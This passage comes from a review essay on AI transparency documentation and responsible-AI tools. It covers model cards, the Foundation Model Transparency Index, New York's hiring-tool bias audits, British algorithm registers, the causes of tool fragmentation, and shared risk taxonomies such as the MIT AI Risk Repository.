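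A later study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), examined 100 cards from the same platform. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 60% covered unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered interpretability. The two studies chose and coded their cards differently, so the rise in coverage of evaluation from 15.4% to over 90% is not good evidence of progress. Interpretability is not among the usual sections Liang and colleagues list, so developers who followed a standard template may never have seen a prompt for it. In both studies, though, developers covered technical details more often than the limits of their models.

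### Disclosure by the largest developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation model, a general-purpose model on which people build other products. It has 100 indicators, such as whether the company discloses the energy used to train the model. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

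The averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. These newcomers do not explain the whole fall, because six companies scored lower than in 2024: Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter indicators could account for some of these losses. The clearest evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. For example, AI21 Labs published its computing use, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

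The index also shows that a request backed by a public ranking can get companies to disclose more. In 2023 the researchers gathered whatever companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's 21-point rise. In 2025 the researchers collected the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had taken part the year before. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive or that it didn't spend time on the index. Either way the public has less information, but the score doesn't show whether the company keeps good records internally.

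Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* examines whether developers published results on shared benchmarks for seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported results on the main tests of capability, such as general knowledge and programming. The report also checked nine responsible AI benchmarks, on subjects such as social bias, factual accuracy and resistance to harmful requests. Most of the 63 combinations of model and benchmark had no reported result. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine.

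A developer with an empty entry may still have tested its model for safety. Stanford HAI points out that companies run their own evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but seldom publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Developers also have a good reason to avoid a shared test of fairness, since the right measure depends on how the model is used. That reason is weaker for tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because those tests vary less from one use to another.

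### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to choose candidates for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. According to the department's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races or gives them high scores, but the law sets no minimum result. An employer can therefore lawfully post an audit showing that its tool fails the four-fifths rule, although other discrimination laws still apply.

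Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, organised 155 students at Cornell University to look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. Each student searched as a determined job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

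The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. More seriously, nobody outside the 391 employers knows how many of them were required to post anything.

### Why silence is ambiguous

The law applies when a tool "substantially assists" or replaces an employer's judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover the same software at one company and not at another.

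Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring applicants. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a written test 30% each. The score counts for more than any other factor, so the law applies. The other company gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. As long as it never uses the score to overrule other evidence, it needs no audit. An applicant sees the same online form at both companies and cannot find out the weights. Each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and there is no formal way to challenge that decision.

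Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". They list seven explanations for a missing document:

- The employer does not use an automated tool of this kind.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It notifies candidates by email or post.
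- It has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Outsiders cannot tell an employer that doesn't use a covered tool from one that uses a covered tool and breaks the law by hiding its audit. If only 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 audits would mean that 90% had complied, but if 200 used them, the rate would be 9%. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

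Employers also have a reason to keep an unfavourable audit private. Fines are at most $1,500 a day per violation, or about $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios between groups' selection rates fell below the four-fifths threshold. The number could be this low because employers withheld unfavourable audits or because the software was fair.

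The pattern is less striking in a larger collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below the threshold. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, so most individual ratios could still be above the threshold. Still, quite a few employers evidently published results that a lawyer could use against them.

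### What the audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies are violating it. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The law requires a new audit each year for a tool that stays in use, but some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using their tools.

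The audits that employers did post were often incomplete. The law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. More than half contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the one that has the highest rate. Some auditors used invented test data. One generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results could not show how the tool treated anyone.

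Missing information about applicants matters even more. Suppose a tool selects 50% of the men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.8, which passes the four-fifths rule. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the tool could have selected from 40 to 90 of 150 women, or 27% to 60%. The ratio could then be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They deliberately made the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

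A regulator who read the audits closely would have seen most of these faults. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

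The city also relied mainly on complaints to find violations. To complain, an applicant had to suspect that a company was using a covered tool and then get the complaint to the right office, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. A lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may now be stronger. According to *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 client note from the law firm WilmerHale, the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. Both studies of the audits ended well before these changes, so they describe a compulsory tool when enforcement was weak.

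### Government registers

In November 2021 the British government created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to publish how and why they use an algorithmic tool. Use was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to complete it. Public bodies had published 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, gives a total of 125 by early 2026.

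Completion rose sharply after the change, but the announcement was not the only cause. Elena Hess-Rheingans, an official responsible for the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreeing something in a meeting does not mean teams will immediately submit their records. So her team drew up a plan for working with departments. Departments also had to identify which of their tools the standard covered, giving officials a list to work through. New York has no comparable list of employers' hiring tools.

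Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for every covered tool they had identified by March of that year. It is too strong to call the result "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms, as the page does, because departments drew up the lists themselves, and the target left out tools identified after March and many public agencies that operate at arm's length from ministers. No independent estimate of the number of tools in use is available.

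A tool may also lack a British record because it is exempt. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows organisations to withhold information that could, for example, hamper law enforcement or help people cheat a system. Local councils and other bodies outside central government are only encouraged to take part, so a missing record from a council does not indicate a breach.

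Canada's published impact assessments require similar care to interpret. A missing assessment could mean that the rules don't cover the system, that the system is still in development and the final results are not yet due, or that the department has not met its obligations. Counting the published assessments would not distinguish these cases without a separate list of federal systems.

Even a growing register can be hard to interpret. New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. In August, City & State (2026) described a state Comptroller's report that covered this practice. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may be using more tools, or they may have become better at reporting them.

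### Does compulsion help?

The following table compares the documents by how strongly anyone required them.

| Document | Status | Possible users | Count | A gap can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, 2022 | voluntary | 74,970 models | 32,111 | an unused model, or documents elsewhere |
| Company report for the transparency index, 2025 | requested | 13 scored companies | 7 | secrecy, or little interest in the index |
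| New York bias audit, 2023 | compulsory for covered tools | unknown, among 391 employers | 18 | no covered tool, or a breach |
| British record, before mid-2024 | voluntary for most of the period | unknown | 6 | no tool, or no interest |
| British record, early 2026 | compulsory for central departments | departments' own lists, plus other bodies' tools | 125 | an exemption, a tool outside the rules or an overdue record |

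The British figures are the best evidence that making a form mandatory leads more departments to complete it, because they cover the same form before and after the requirement began. The comparison is not controlled, since departments were probably adopting more AI at the same time and also received help with the form. But a twentyfold increase in under two years is too large for new tools alone to explain. New York's requirement came with no list of covered employers and little checking, and it produced few documents that anyone could find.

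There is much less evidence that compulsion improves quality. The British counts do not measure quality, and many of New York's audits lacked information that the law explicitly requires. The Canadian employment insurance form, which contained repeated answers, was also compulsory. The best voluntary documents can be very thorough. IBM scored 95 in an index that no company had to cooperate with, and on Hugging Face, the cards of popular models were more than twice as likely to discuss limitations as the average card.

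These comparisons probably make mandatory documentation look worse than it is, because organisations that volunteer tend to take documentation seriously already. A legal duty also brings in reluctant organisations, so the average document may get worse even though the public learns about more systems. To separate these effects, researchers would have to grade the same organisations' documents before and after a duty took effect.

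### Records and reported growth

In interviews, practitioners have described much more use of AI ethics tools since about 2023. Stanford HAI reports that in a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Over the same period, the average score on the transparency index also fell.

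These findings can all be correct. A company can have a policy without using a tool, and it may run more tests while publishing fewer results, as the New York auditors' clients did when they paid for audits and kept them private. The populations also differ, since the index covers 13 developers of foundation models while the survey covers businesses in many industries. The large study of model cards can't resolve the differences between these findings, because its data come from 2022, before most of the reported growth.

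Of these records, only the British register clearly shows more use over those years, and it grew after the government made it compulsory. For private companies, public records neither confirm nor rule out the growth that practitioners describe. A company could fix a hiring tool because of an internal fairness test without leaving any public record, but a rejected applicant would have no way to check that the company had run the test or acted on the result.

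## Why the tools are developed in isolation

Researchers have mostly asked why organisations fail to act on their principles, which is a different question from why people keep making new tools without building on existing ones. In *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI*, Schiff, Rakova, Ayesh and colleagues (2021) offer six answers to the first question: weak incentives, the complexity of AI's effects, the divide between disciplines, responsibility spread over many people, poor handling of knowledge inside organisations, and too many tools. They drew these from earlier literature, did not test them, and asked others to investigate further.

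Only some of the six help answer the second question. If nobody at a bank knows who is responsible for fairness, a toolkit may go unused, but that doesn't lead anyone to write another toolkit. The same is true of most of the workplace barriers in the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues.

### How isolated the tools are

No one appears to have systematically counted how often the makers of AI ethics tools cite, import or extend one another's work. Scattered evidence suggests that they reuse software more than forms such as checklists. Singapore's AI Verify includes SHAP, a bias auditing program for beginners runs on Fairlearn, and Digital Catapult's framework ends by referring start-ups to existing software libraries. A programmer can import a package with one line of code and get its corrections with the next update, whereas questions from another organisation's checklist have to be copied,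 and the copy doesn't change when the original improves. If the borrower doesn't credit the source, outsiders may mistake the result for independent work, so forms could be less isolated than they look.

For open-source software, researchers could measure reuse fairly easily, because programs usually list the packages they depend on. This would miss private use inside companies, and it would not explain cases like AI Fairness 360, whose makers reviewed seven earlier packages before releasing their own.

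*Seeing Like a Toolkit*, in which Wong, Madaio and Merrill examined how toolkits portray ethical work, gives some information on use but not on reuse. They kept 27 of 57 candidates. The toolkits they dropped included seven that seemed little used and two that were mainly academic papers. They judged use from search rankings, practitioners' lists, contributions to the code and one researcher's knowledge of the industry. They also tended to leave out toolkits that overlapped heavily with ones they had already chosen, so their 27 are probably more varied than the field as a whole.

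### Principles that allow many readings

Mittelstadt argued that two teams can turn the same principle into contradictory tools. The best evidence that the principles are vague enough to allow this comes from *The AI ethical network and its implementation*, Palladino's analysis of 61 ethics documents. The documents used the same label for different concepts and different labels for the same concept, so Palladino coded them by hand, separating each principle from the more specific requirements that the documents attached to it.

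| Principle (share of documents) | Most common requirement | Some less common requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (88.5%) | explainability, 82.0% | notifying people, 37.7%; access to data and code, 13.1% |
| Fairness (63.9%) | preventing bias, 78.7% | inclusive design, 34.4%; sharing benefits widely, 18.0% |
| Privacy (75.4%) | control over one's data, 31.1% | consent, 21.3%; collecting less data, 4.9% |

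The documents agree fairly well on explainability and on preventing bias. They agree much less on privacy, where each requirement appears in less than a third of them. One developer could reasonably implement privacy as a consent form and another as software that removes names from data, and the two tools would have almost nothing in common. Palladino lists seven requirements under transparency alone, which a document could combine in 127 ways.

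Palladino also mapped which items appeared together in the same paragraphs. Every document shared some vocabulary with others. Palladino had classed auditing under accountability, but it was more closely connected to transparency. Palladino concludes that the organisations share a vocabulary but not a framework of norms.

This analysis shows that the documents can be interpreted in different ways. It does not examine how any toolmaker used a document to build a product, so the effect of these interpretations on tools is still an inference. Vague principles also can't explain all the duplication. They would lead people to build different tools, but several fairness packages compute largely the same measures.

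Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people work out what a principle means while dealing with particular data, users and technical limits. They dispute the view that organisations start with a fixed principle and then implement it well or badly. They also argue that choices which look technical, such as what data to link, are often ethical choices. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems used against human trafficking.

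Two of the interviewees took opposite views of privacy. One worked for an organisation that had built a chatbot for possible victims of exploitation. An abuser could be watching the screen, so the chatbot has no user accounts, does not collect IP addresses and resets after two hours without activity. The other, an investigator who works with data from the dark web, wanted to use as much data as possible to find victims, and thought of privacy mainly as securing the data already collected. The first would need a tool that checks how little data a system keeps, and the second would need one that checks where data came from and who can access it.

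Do-Ngoc and Carmel group such views into four outlooks, which they call moral economies. The first focuses on the affected person's safety and control, the second on finding hidden exploitation, the third on companies' risks and legal compliance, and the fourth on whether data represent people accurately. All the interviewees opposed trafficking, but their interpretations still differed.

The study's findings are a good reason to doubt that more precise wording would settle which tools people need, but they are a weaker objection to sharing tools. The chatbot's makers and the investigator could use the same test to check whether deleted data are gone, even if they disagree about when to delete them. One team in the study changed the questions, languages and interface of its screening tool for exploited workers as it expanded to other countries, so a tool can be adapted for use in a new setting.

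The idea of a gap between principle and practice is also still partly correct. One interviewee had concluded that responsible design required long contact with the people a system would affect, but had neither the money nor the connections to arrange it. The interviewee could not act on this commitment, even if it was formed during the work. The study relies on participants' own accounts. They were building anti-trafficking systems, so the findings may not apply to people who make ethics tools.

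### Disciplines that work separately

Schiff and colleagues describe opposite failings among engineers and social scientists. Engineers tend to choose one measurable definition of fairness and may overlook how a judge or loan officer will react to the system's output. Social scientists see those wider effects, but their frameworks can be too vague to build into software, and some of their remedies, such as changing companies' motives, are outside an engineer's control. If each group writes for its own colleagues, it will tend to produce its own tools. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the article, adds that developers may make little use of methods from outside engineering unless someone translates them.

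Training seems to keep the disciplines apart. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 review of about 200 courses on AI, machine learning and data science, which found that little more than one in ten mentioned ethics in the syllabus or course description. This finding applies to students of that period and does not show what toolmakers read or cite.

The tools show a similar division. Palladino's *Filling the gap between principle and practice* reviewed tools mostly from 2016 to 2020 and found that those for governing an organisation fitted poorly with those for changing software. For instance, a bank's assessment form may include a question about whether the team has measured bias, but no guidance on who should choose the measure. A toolkit will compute the measure but usually has no procedure for questioning the choice. Palladino did not try to cover every tool, and separate disciplines are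 only one possible cause of the division. Palladino also suggests that companies prefer technical tools because their results are measurable and ready to use.

*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025, University of Cambridge repository) describes a divide between toolkits made in industry and those made in universities. Drawing on earlier research, it argues that industry toolkits often reduce ethics to a box-ticking exercise, while academic ones tend to be abstract and remote from industrial work. In response, academics in Britain worked with an industry team in Italy on a toolkit that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act and also raises wider social questions.

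If tools are worse when teams develop them separately, this kind of collaboration should improve them. It won't necessarily reduce the number of tools, because the two teams still produced a new toolkit.

### Credit for making something new

Researchers can publish a paper about a new tool, but seldom about repairing an old one. If hiring and promotion depend on papers, academics have a reason to start new tools and abandon old ones. This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in AI ethics. *The AI field needs translational Ethical AI research* (Schaich Borg, 2022) describes a wide gap between what researchers publish and what people who make AI do every day. A reward system that favours new work could cause this gap, but so could a lack of contact with industry.

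One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees credited a research institute with giving the team the "luxury of time" for fieldwork and repeated revisions. Another, with a background in civil society, described tools that nobody kept working on after the staff left. A third said that the real customer of a non-profit project is the donor, and a donor may prefer to announce something new.

The shortage of credit for such work seems to extend beyond universities to companies. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes technology companies, says in its blog post *Bridging AI Principles to Practice with ABOUT ML* that development teams often get no reward for the careful work of establishing good practices. Finding out whether the problem is worse in universities would require following tools from different kinds of maker for several years and recording who still fixes them.

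### Companies' own systems and reputations

Technology companies helped make 16 of the 27 toolkits that Wong and colleagues studied. Several toolkits work only, or best, with particular software. Amazon offers its bias measurements inside SageMaker, its platform for building models. Google designed some of its tools for TensorFlow, its machine learning library, or for its cloud service. Another toolkit is for Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data.

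Separate company platforms can explain duplicate tools that vague principles cannot. Suppose Amazon's and Google's tools both compare loan approval rates for men and women. A bank that builds its models on Google's service would still have to move data or write extra code to use Amazon's tool, so Google has a reason to provide its own. This is convenient for the bank, but it means two programs do the same calculation.

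The technical ties are visible in the toolkits' documentation, but the commercial motive is harder to establish. Palladino attributes the fragmentation partly to companies seeking a competitive advantage and wanting to be ready for regulation, but does not test either motive. Eleven of the 27 toolkits include open-source code that competitors can inspect and often adapt, so not all companies are trying to keep customers on their own platforms.

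Companies also publish ethical schemes under their own names. *Responsible AI* (2024), a study of research publications, mentions Microsoft's six principles, including fairness and inclusiveness, and Accenture's four "pillars": organisational, operational, technical and reputational. Microsoft's principles are aims, while Accenture's pillars are areas of a business, so a client that used both would have to work out how they relate.

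Critics would add that a company may publish ethical commitments or tools mainly to improve its image. This practice, called ethics washing, aims to win trust or delay regulation without changing how the company works. Such a company benefits from announcing a tool even if nobody uses it. It also has little reason to adopt a competitor's tool, since that would bring it less publicity than publishing its own.

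Morley and colleagues criticised flexible tools for letting a company choose its own reading of a principle, a practice they call ethics shopping. It gets easier as the number of tools grows. Morley and colleagues cite research showing that some explanations of a model can conceal injustice, so a company could use a transparency tool to make an unfair model look acceptable.

Schiff and colleagues take a more charitable view. They see a company as a coalition of people with different aims, so an engineer may build a toolkit out of real concern while the marketing department promotes it for other reasons. In *Regulation and Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Bakiner accepts that the charge of ethics washing is partly true but argues that a sincere community of developers, researchers and activists has also emerged.

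Commercial insincerity cannot be the whole explanation, because similar gaps exist where profit matters less. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) draws on 22 expert interviews and reports a gap between principles and practice in transparency and explainability at the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster. Several of the anti-trafficking projects also had no commercial purpose. An unused tool is weak evidence of bad faith, since staff who lack time also leave tools made in good faith unused.

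Investigators could get better evidence from inside the company that released a tool. They could ask whether the company requires its own teams to use it, whether a result has ever delayed a launch, and whether the tool still had a maintenance budget a year after the announcement. Companies rarely publish this information, so although it is reasonable to think that some tools are ethics washing, it is impossible to say what share.

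### Laws that differ and laws that leave room

Some tools, such as the impact assessment forms, differ because their users have different legal duties. For example, the makers of Audit-AI, a program for detecting discrimination, based it on American hiring guidelines, including the guidelines' threshold for statistical significance. An American employer may want exactly this, but Wong and colleagues point out that the documentation does not address whether the same definition of fairness suits other countries or uses.

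A single law can also lead to many tools. Palladino noted that the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act set requirements for high-risk systems but let providers decide how to meet them, using standards, other specifications or general engineering knowledge. Each company could therefore write its own procedure. Palladino thinks the approach can be justified, because a method fixed in law may soon be out of date, but objects that developers' choices get too little outside oversight.

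International standards for managing AI were still at an early stage when Palladino wrote, but ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 have since been published. If a lack of standards was a major cause of fragmentation, tools made since then should resemble one another more than older tools do. Nobody seems to have made that comparison yet.

### No regular funding for validation

Few AI ethics tools have any evidence of their effects, so users can't easily identify and abandon the bad ones, as customers eventually do in most markets. A bank can see that a checklist is short and well designed, but not whether it would help staff notice an unfair loan model.

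Choosing among untested tools also takes time. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 938 tools in the OECD's catalogue would take about 234 hours, or nearly six working weeks. Schiff and colleagues argue that such demands lead organisations to overlook useful tools, and that perhaps only well-documented ones, often from wealthy companies or universities, are practical to use. The time needed could also encourage people to make new tools, since a manager who can write a checklist in three days has little reason to search for six weeks. If the manager publishes the checklist, the next person has one more tool to consider.

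Schiff and colleagues recommend an overarching framework to help people choose among the tools. Their main example is IEEE 7010, a standard they helped develop for assessing AI's effects on well-being. It covers 12 areas of life, including health, work and the environment. That breadth could help users find more specific tools, but the standard also adds another framework for organisations to evaluate.

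Some funders pay for building tools. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funded the work on the Cambridge toolkit, for example. But no organisation appears to be responsible for regularly funding independent trials, which are expensive and may show that a sponsor's earlier investment did not work. Some selection happens anyway, since the same few products keep appearing in industry studies. However, users may be choosing these products for their documentation or their makers' names, neither of which is evidence that a product improves AI systems.

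### What would count against each explanation

No one has directly tested any of these explanations. Doing so would require comparing toolmakers who differ in one respect, such as discipline or funding, to see whether some reuse existing work more than others.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague principles | documents attach different requirements to the same principle | makers who start from one detailed definition still produce incompatible tools |
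| Separate disciplines | forms and software fit together poorly; the cause is inferred | makers cite tools from other disciplines as often as from their own |
| Academic credit | inferred | universities maintain their tools as long as other makers do |
| Companies' own software | visible in documentation | companies keep writing duplicates even when importing a competitor's tool is easy |
| Reputation | inferred | most publishers' own teams use the tools and change products as a result |
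| Different laws | visible in some tools | tools for the same law differ as much as tools for different laws |
| No funding for validation | the lack of trials is well documented; its effect on the number of tools is inferred | users ignore good trial results when they choose a tool |

Several causes could also act together. For example, a company might choose a convenient interpretation of fairness, build it into its own platform and never face a trial that exposes that interpretation's weaknesses.

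### Telling useful variety from duplication

Fewer or better connected tools would not necessarily be an improvement, although calling the field fragmented implies that they would. Loan officers, police officers and doctors have different duties, so they may need different tools. ALGO-CARE, an assessment for criminal justice, covers whether officers keep their discretion when they use an algorithm, and Schiff and colleagues want more guidance for particular sectors and uses. Wong and colleagues warn that a toolkit designed to work anywhere leaves out local circumstances, which its users must then account for, often without the training to do so. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees wondered whether applying Western ideas of human rights in Asia could become another form of colonialism.

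These arguments justify asking different questions in different settings, but not having ten organisations write the same question separately. A two-step test that compares single questions or calculations, instead of whole tools, helps distinguish justified differences from duplication.

First, the makers have to name a difference in law, field of work, users or affected people that explains why their version of an item departs from an existing one. Second, a team tries the existing version, with its terms translated where necessary. The new version is useful if the team then misses a legal duty or a harm, or finds the existing version much harder to use, and it is a duplicate if nothing gets worse.

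Suppose a bank and a hospital each have a checklist of 40 questions. Twenty-five questions on each cover the same facts, such as who is responsible for the system and what data it uses. Of the bank's other 15, nine concern credit law or appeals by refused applicants. The bank cannot give a reason for having its own versions of the remaining six, and its staff do just as well with the hospital's. The bank therefore needs nine questions of its own and could share 31. A reviewer who compared only the checklists' titles or sectors would count two different tools.

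The privacy tools for the chatbot and the investigator would pass this test. If the chatbot kept the records that an investigator wants, an abuser might find them, and if the investigator's system deleted everything after two hours, it could lose a lead. Two programs that compute the same approval rates would fail the test, unless only one runs on the bank's software. The bank would then have a practical reason to use that one, but the programmers could remove that reason by making the other compatible.

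A duplicate tool is sometimes useful as a check. If a bank runs two programs on the same data and gets different approval rates, at least one program contains an error or the two use different definitions. The bank would not have known this with only one program, though an eighth would add much less than the second.

The first step needs only the tools and their makers' explanations. The second is harder because it requires a way to detect missed harms, which depends on a kind of validation that few tools have. The people a system affects should also help judge the result, because the investigator might see no harm in dropping a question that a user of the chatbot would consider essential.

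## Proposals for shared taxonomies and what they can fix

A bank and a hospital can share most of a checklist only if someone can tell which of their questions are the same. Several groups have tried to make that comparison easier. The OECD designed common fields for describing tools, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled common lists of risks and responses, and an Australian team merged several questionnaires into one. The US standards agency NIST publishes crosswalks, tables that match one framework's items to another's.

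### Common fields for tools

The OECD's 2021 framework came from a working group of experts from government, business, trade unions and universities. The group's June 2020 survey received 75 submissions, 51% of them from the private sector. Some described reusable tools, while others described a single use of AI, such as detecting fraud, or a report on an issue. The group could not sensibly compare such different things, so it included only tools that other people could use.

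The OECD's framework has 25 fields in seven groups: description, origin, type, scope, relevance to international AI principles, potential for adoption, and incentives. Some of the fields would help a buyer because they record how much expertise and money a tool requires, whether anyone updates it, and whether a regulator or collective agreement enforces its use. A small lender could use them to rule out tools it has no staff to run.

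The group tested the fields on seven tools, four of which appear in a shorter account, OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?* The organisations that made the tools supplied the answers, so the test showed that a tool's maker can complete the form, but not that anyone else would give the same answers.

Makers may also claim that their work covers more than it does. In the survey, where makers labelled their own submissions, each lifecycle stage applied to between 49% and 56% of submissions, with deployment at 53%. Academic reviewers, who assigned the labels themselves, found few tools for deployment. The collections differ, but part of the gap could come from who did the labelling.

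Contributors to the OECD's catalogue have since applied many of these fields to hundreds of tools, though they often leave some empty.

### Common lists of risks and responses

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies AI risks instead of tools. To build it, researchers searched for existing classifications of AI risk, asked experts for more, and copied each risk into a database with a quotation and page number (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). They then sorted the risks into the existing classification that fitted best. Whenever a risk did not fit, they changed the categories and tried again.

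The AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies because some of its sources classified the causes of risks and others the resulting harms. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains. If a bank's model wrongly refuses loans to more women than men, the domain taxonomy might classify the risk as "unfair discrimination" and the causal taxonomy as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment".

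The first version of the AI Risk Repository, released in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Version 4 followed in December 2025, and *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Among the 65 frameworks collected by March 2025, the average one mentioned only eight of the repository's 24 subdomains, and none mentioned them all. An organisation that relied on one framework could therefore overlook many kinds of risk.

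In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), the same group collected 831 risk-reducing actions from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories and 23 subcategories. The categories cover governance, technical security, operations, and transparency and accountability. Only 16 actions, including "safety culture" and "avoiding hype", did not fit any category.

The researchers got that 98% fit after adjusting the categories to suit these documents. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) tried the categories on 6,893 news articles describing what people did after AI incidents. Of the 23,994 labels they assigned, 9,629 (40%) needed a new category or subcategory. That share probably overstates the original list's weakness, because one of the new categories is "Avoidance & Denial", and a company doesn't reduce any risk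 by denying responsibility for an incident. Other additions, such as legal enforcement, are harder to dismiss.

The risks and responses are not yet fully linked. Only seven of the 13 documents explicitly matched their actions to risks, and the researchers call a complete mapping a critical next step. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* still labels the response taxonomy a draft.

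There is reasonable evidence that other organisations use the MIT work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 360 citations and quotes Credo AI's head of AI as saying that the company based its framework of governance controls partly on the two taxonomies. These examples come from the maintainers, who have no reason to list organisations that looked at the repository and chose something else.

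A common list also helps readers compare companies, because they can more easily tell whether two companies are discussing the same risk in different words. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked public documents from 200 large companies against the 24 subdomains. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination more often (85%) than the risk that AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones (15%).

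### One merged set of questions

For *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, combined 382 questions from five sources: NIST's framework, the European ALTAI checklist, Canada's impact assessment, Microsoft's template and a framework from the Australian state of New South Wales. They merged similar questions, leaving 293. After trials and further revision, the bank had 245 questions, including 32 added to cover the EU's AI Act and the standard ISO/IEC 42001.

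At most 213 of the final questions therefore come from the original five sources, a reduction of at least 44%. This suggests that well-known forms overlap considerably, although the researchers also reworded questions and may have dropped some for other reasons.

The question bank sorts its questions under Australia's eight AI ethics principles, then into 26 categories and 65 subcategories. It also assigns each question a lifecycle stage and one of three levels. An executive might be asked whether users can understand the system's results, and a developer whether the team tried the simplest suitable model. An internal number links each original question to its source, so a company can see where a requirement came from.

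The researchers tried the question bank on eight scientific projects and then adapted it for a study with 28 companies. The leader of a drug discovery project had not considered who owned chemical formulas stored in university repositories until a question raised it. Users complained that there were too many questions and that some did not suit the stage of their project, so the researchers assigned questions to stages. They did not compare these teams with teams using one of the original forms, so the trials do not show whether merging the forms helped.

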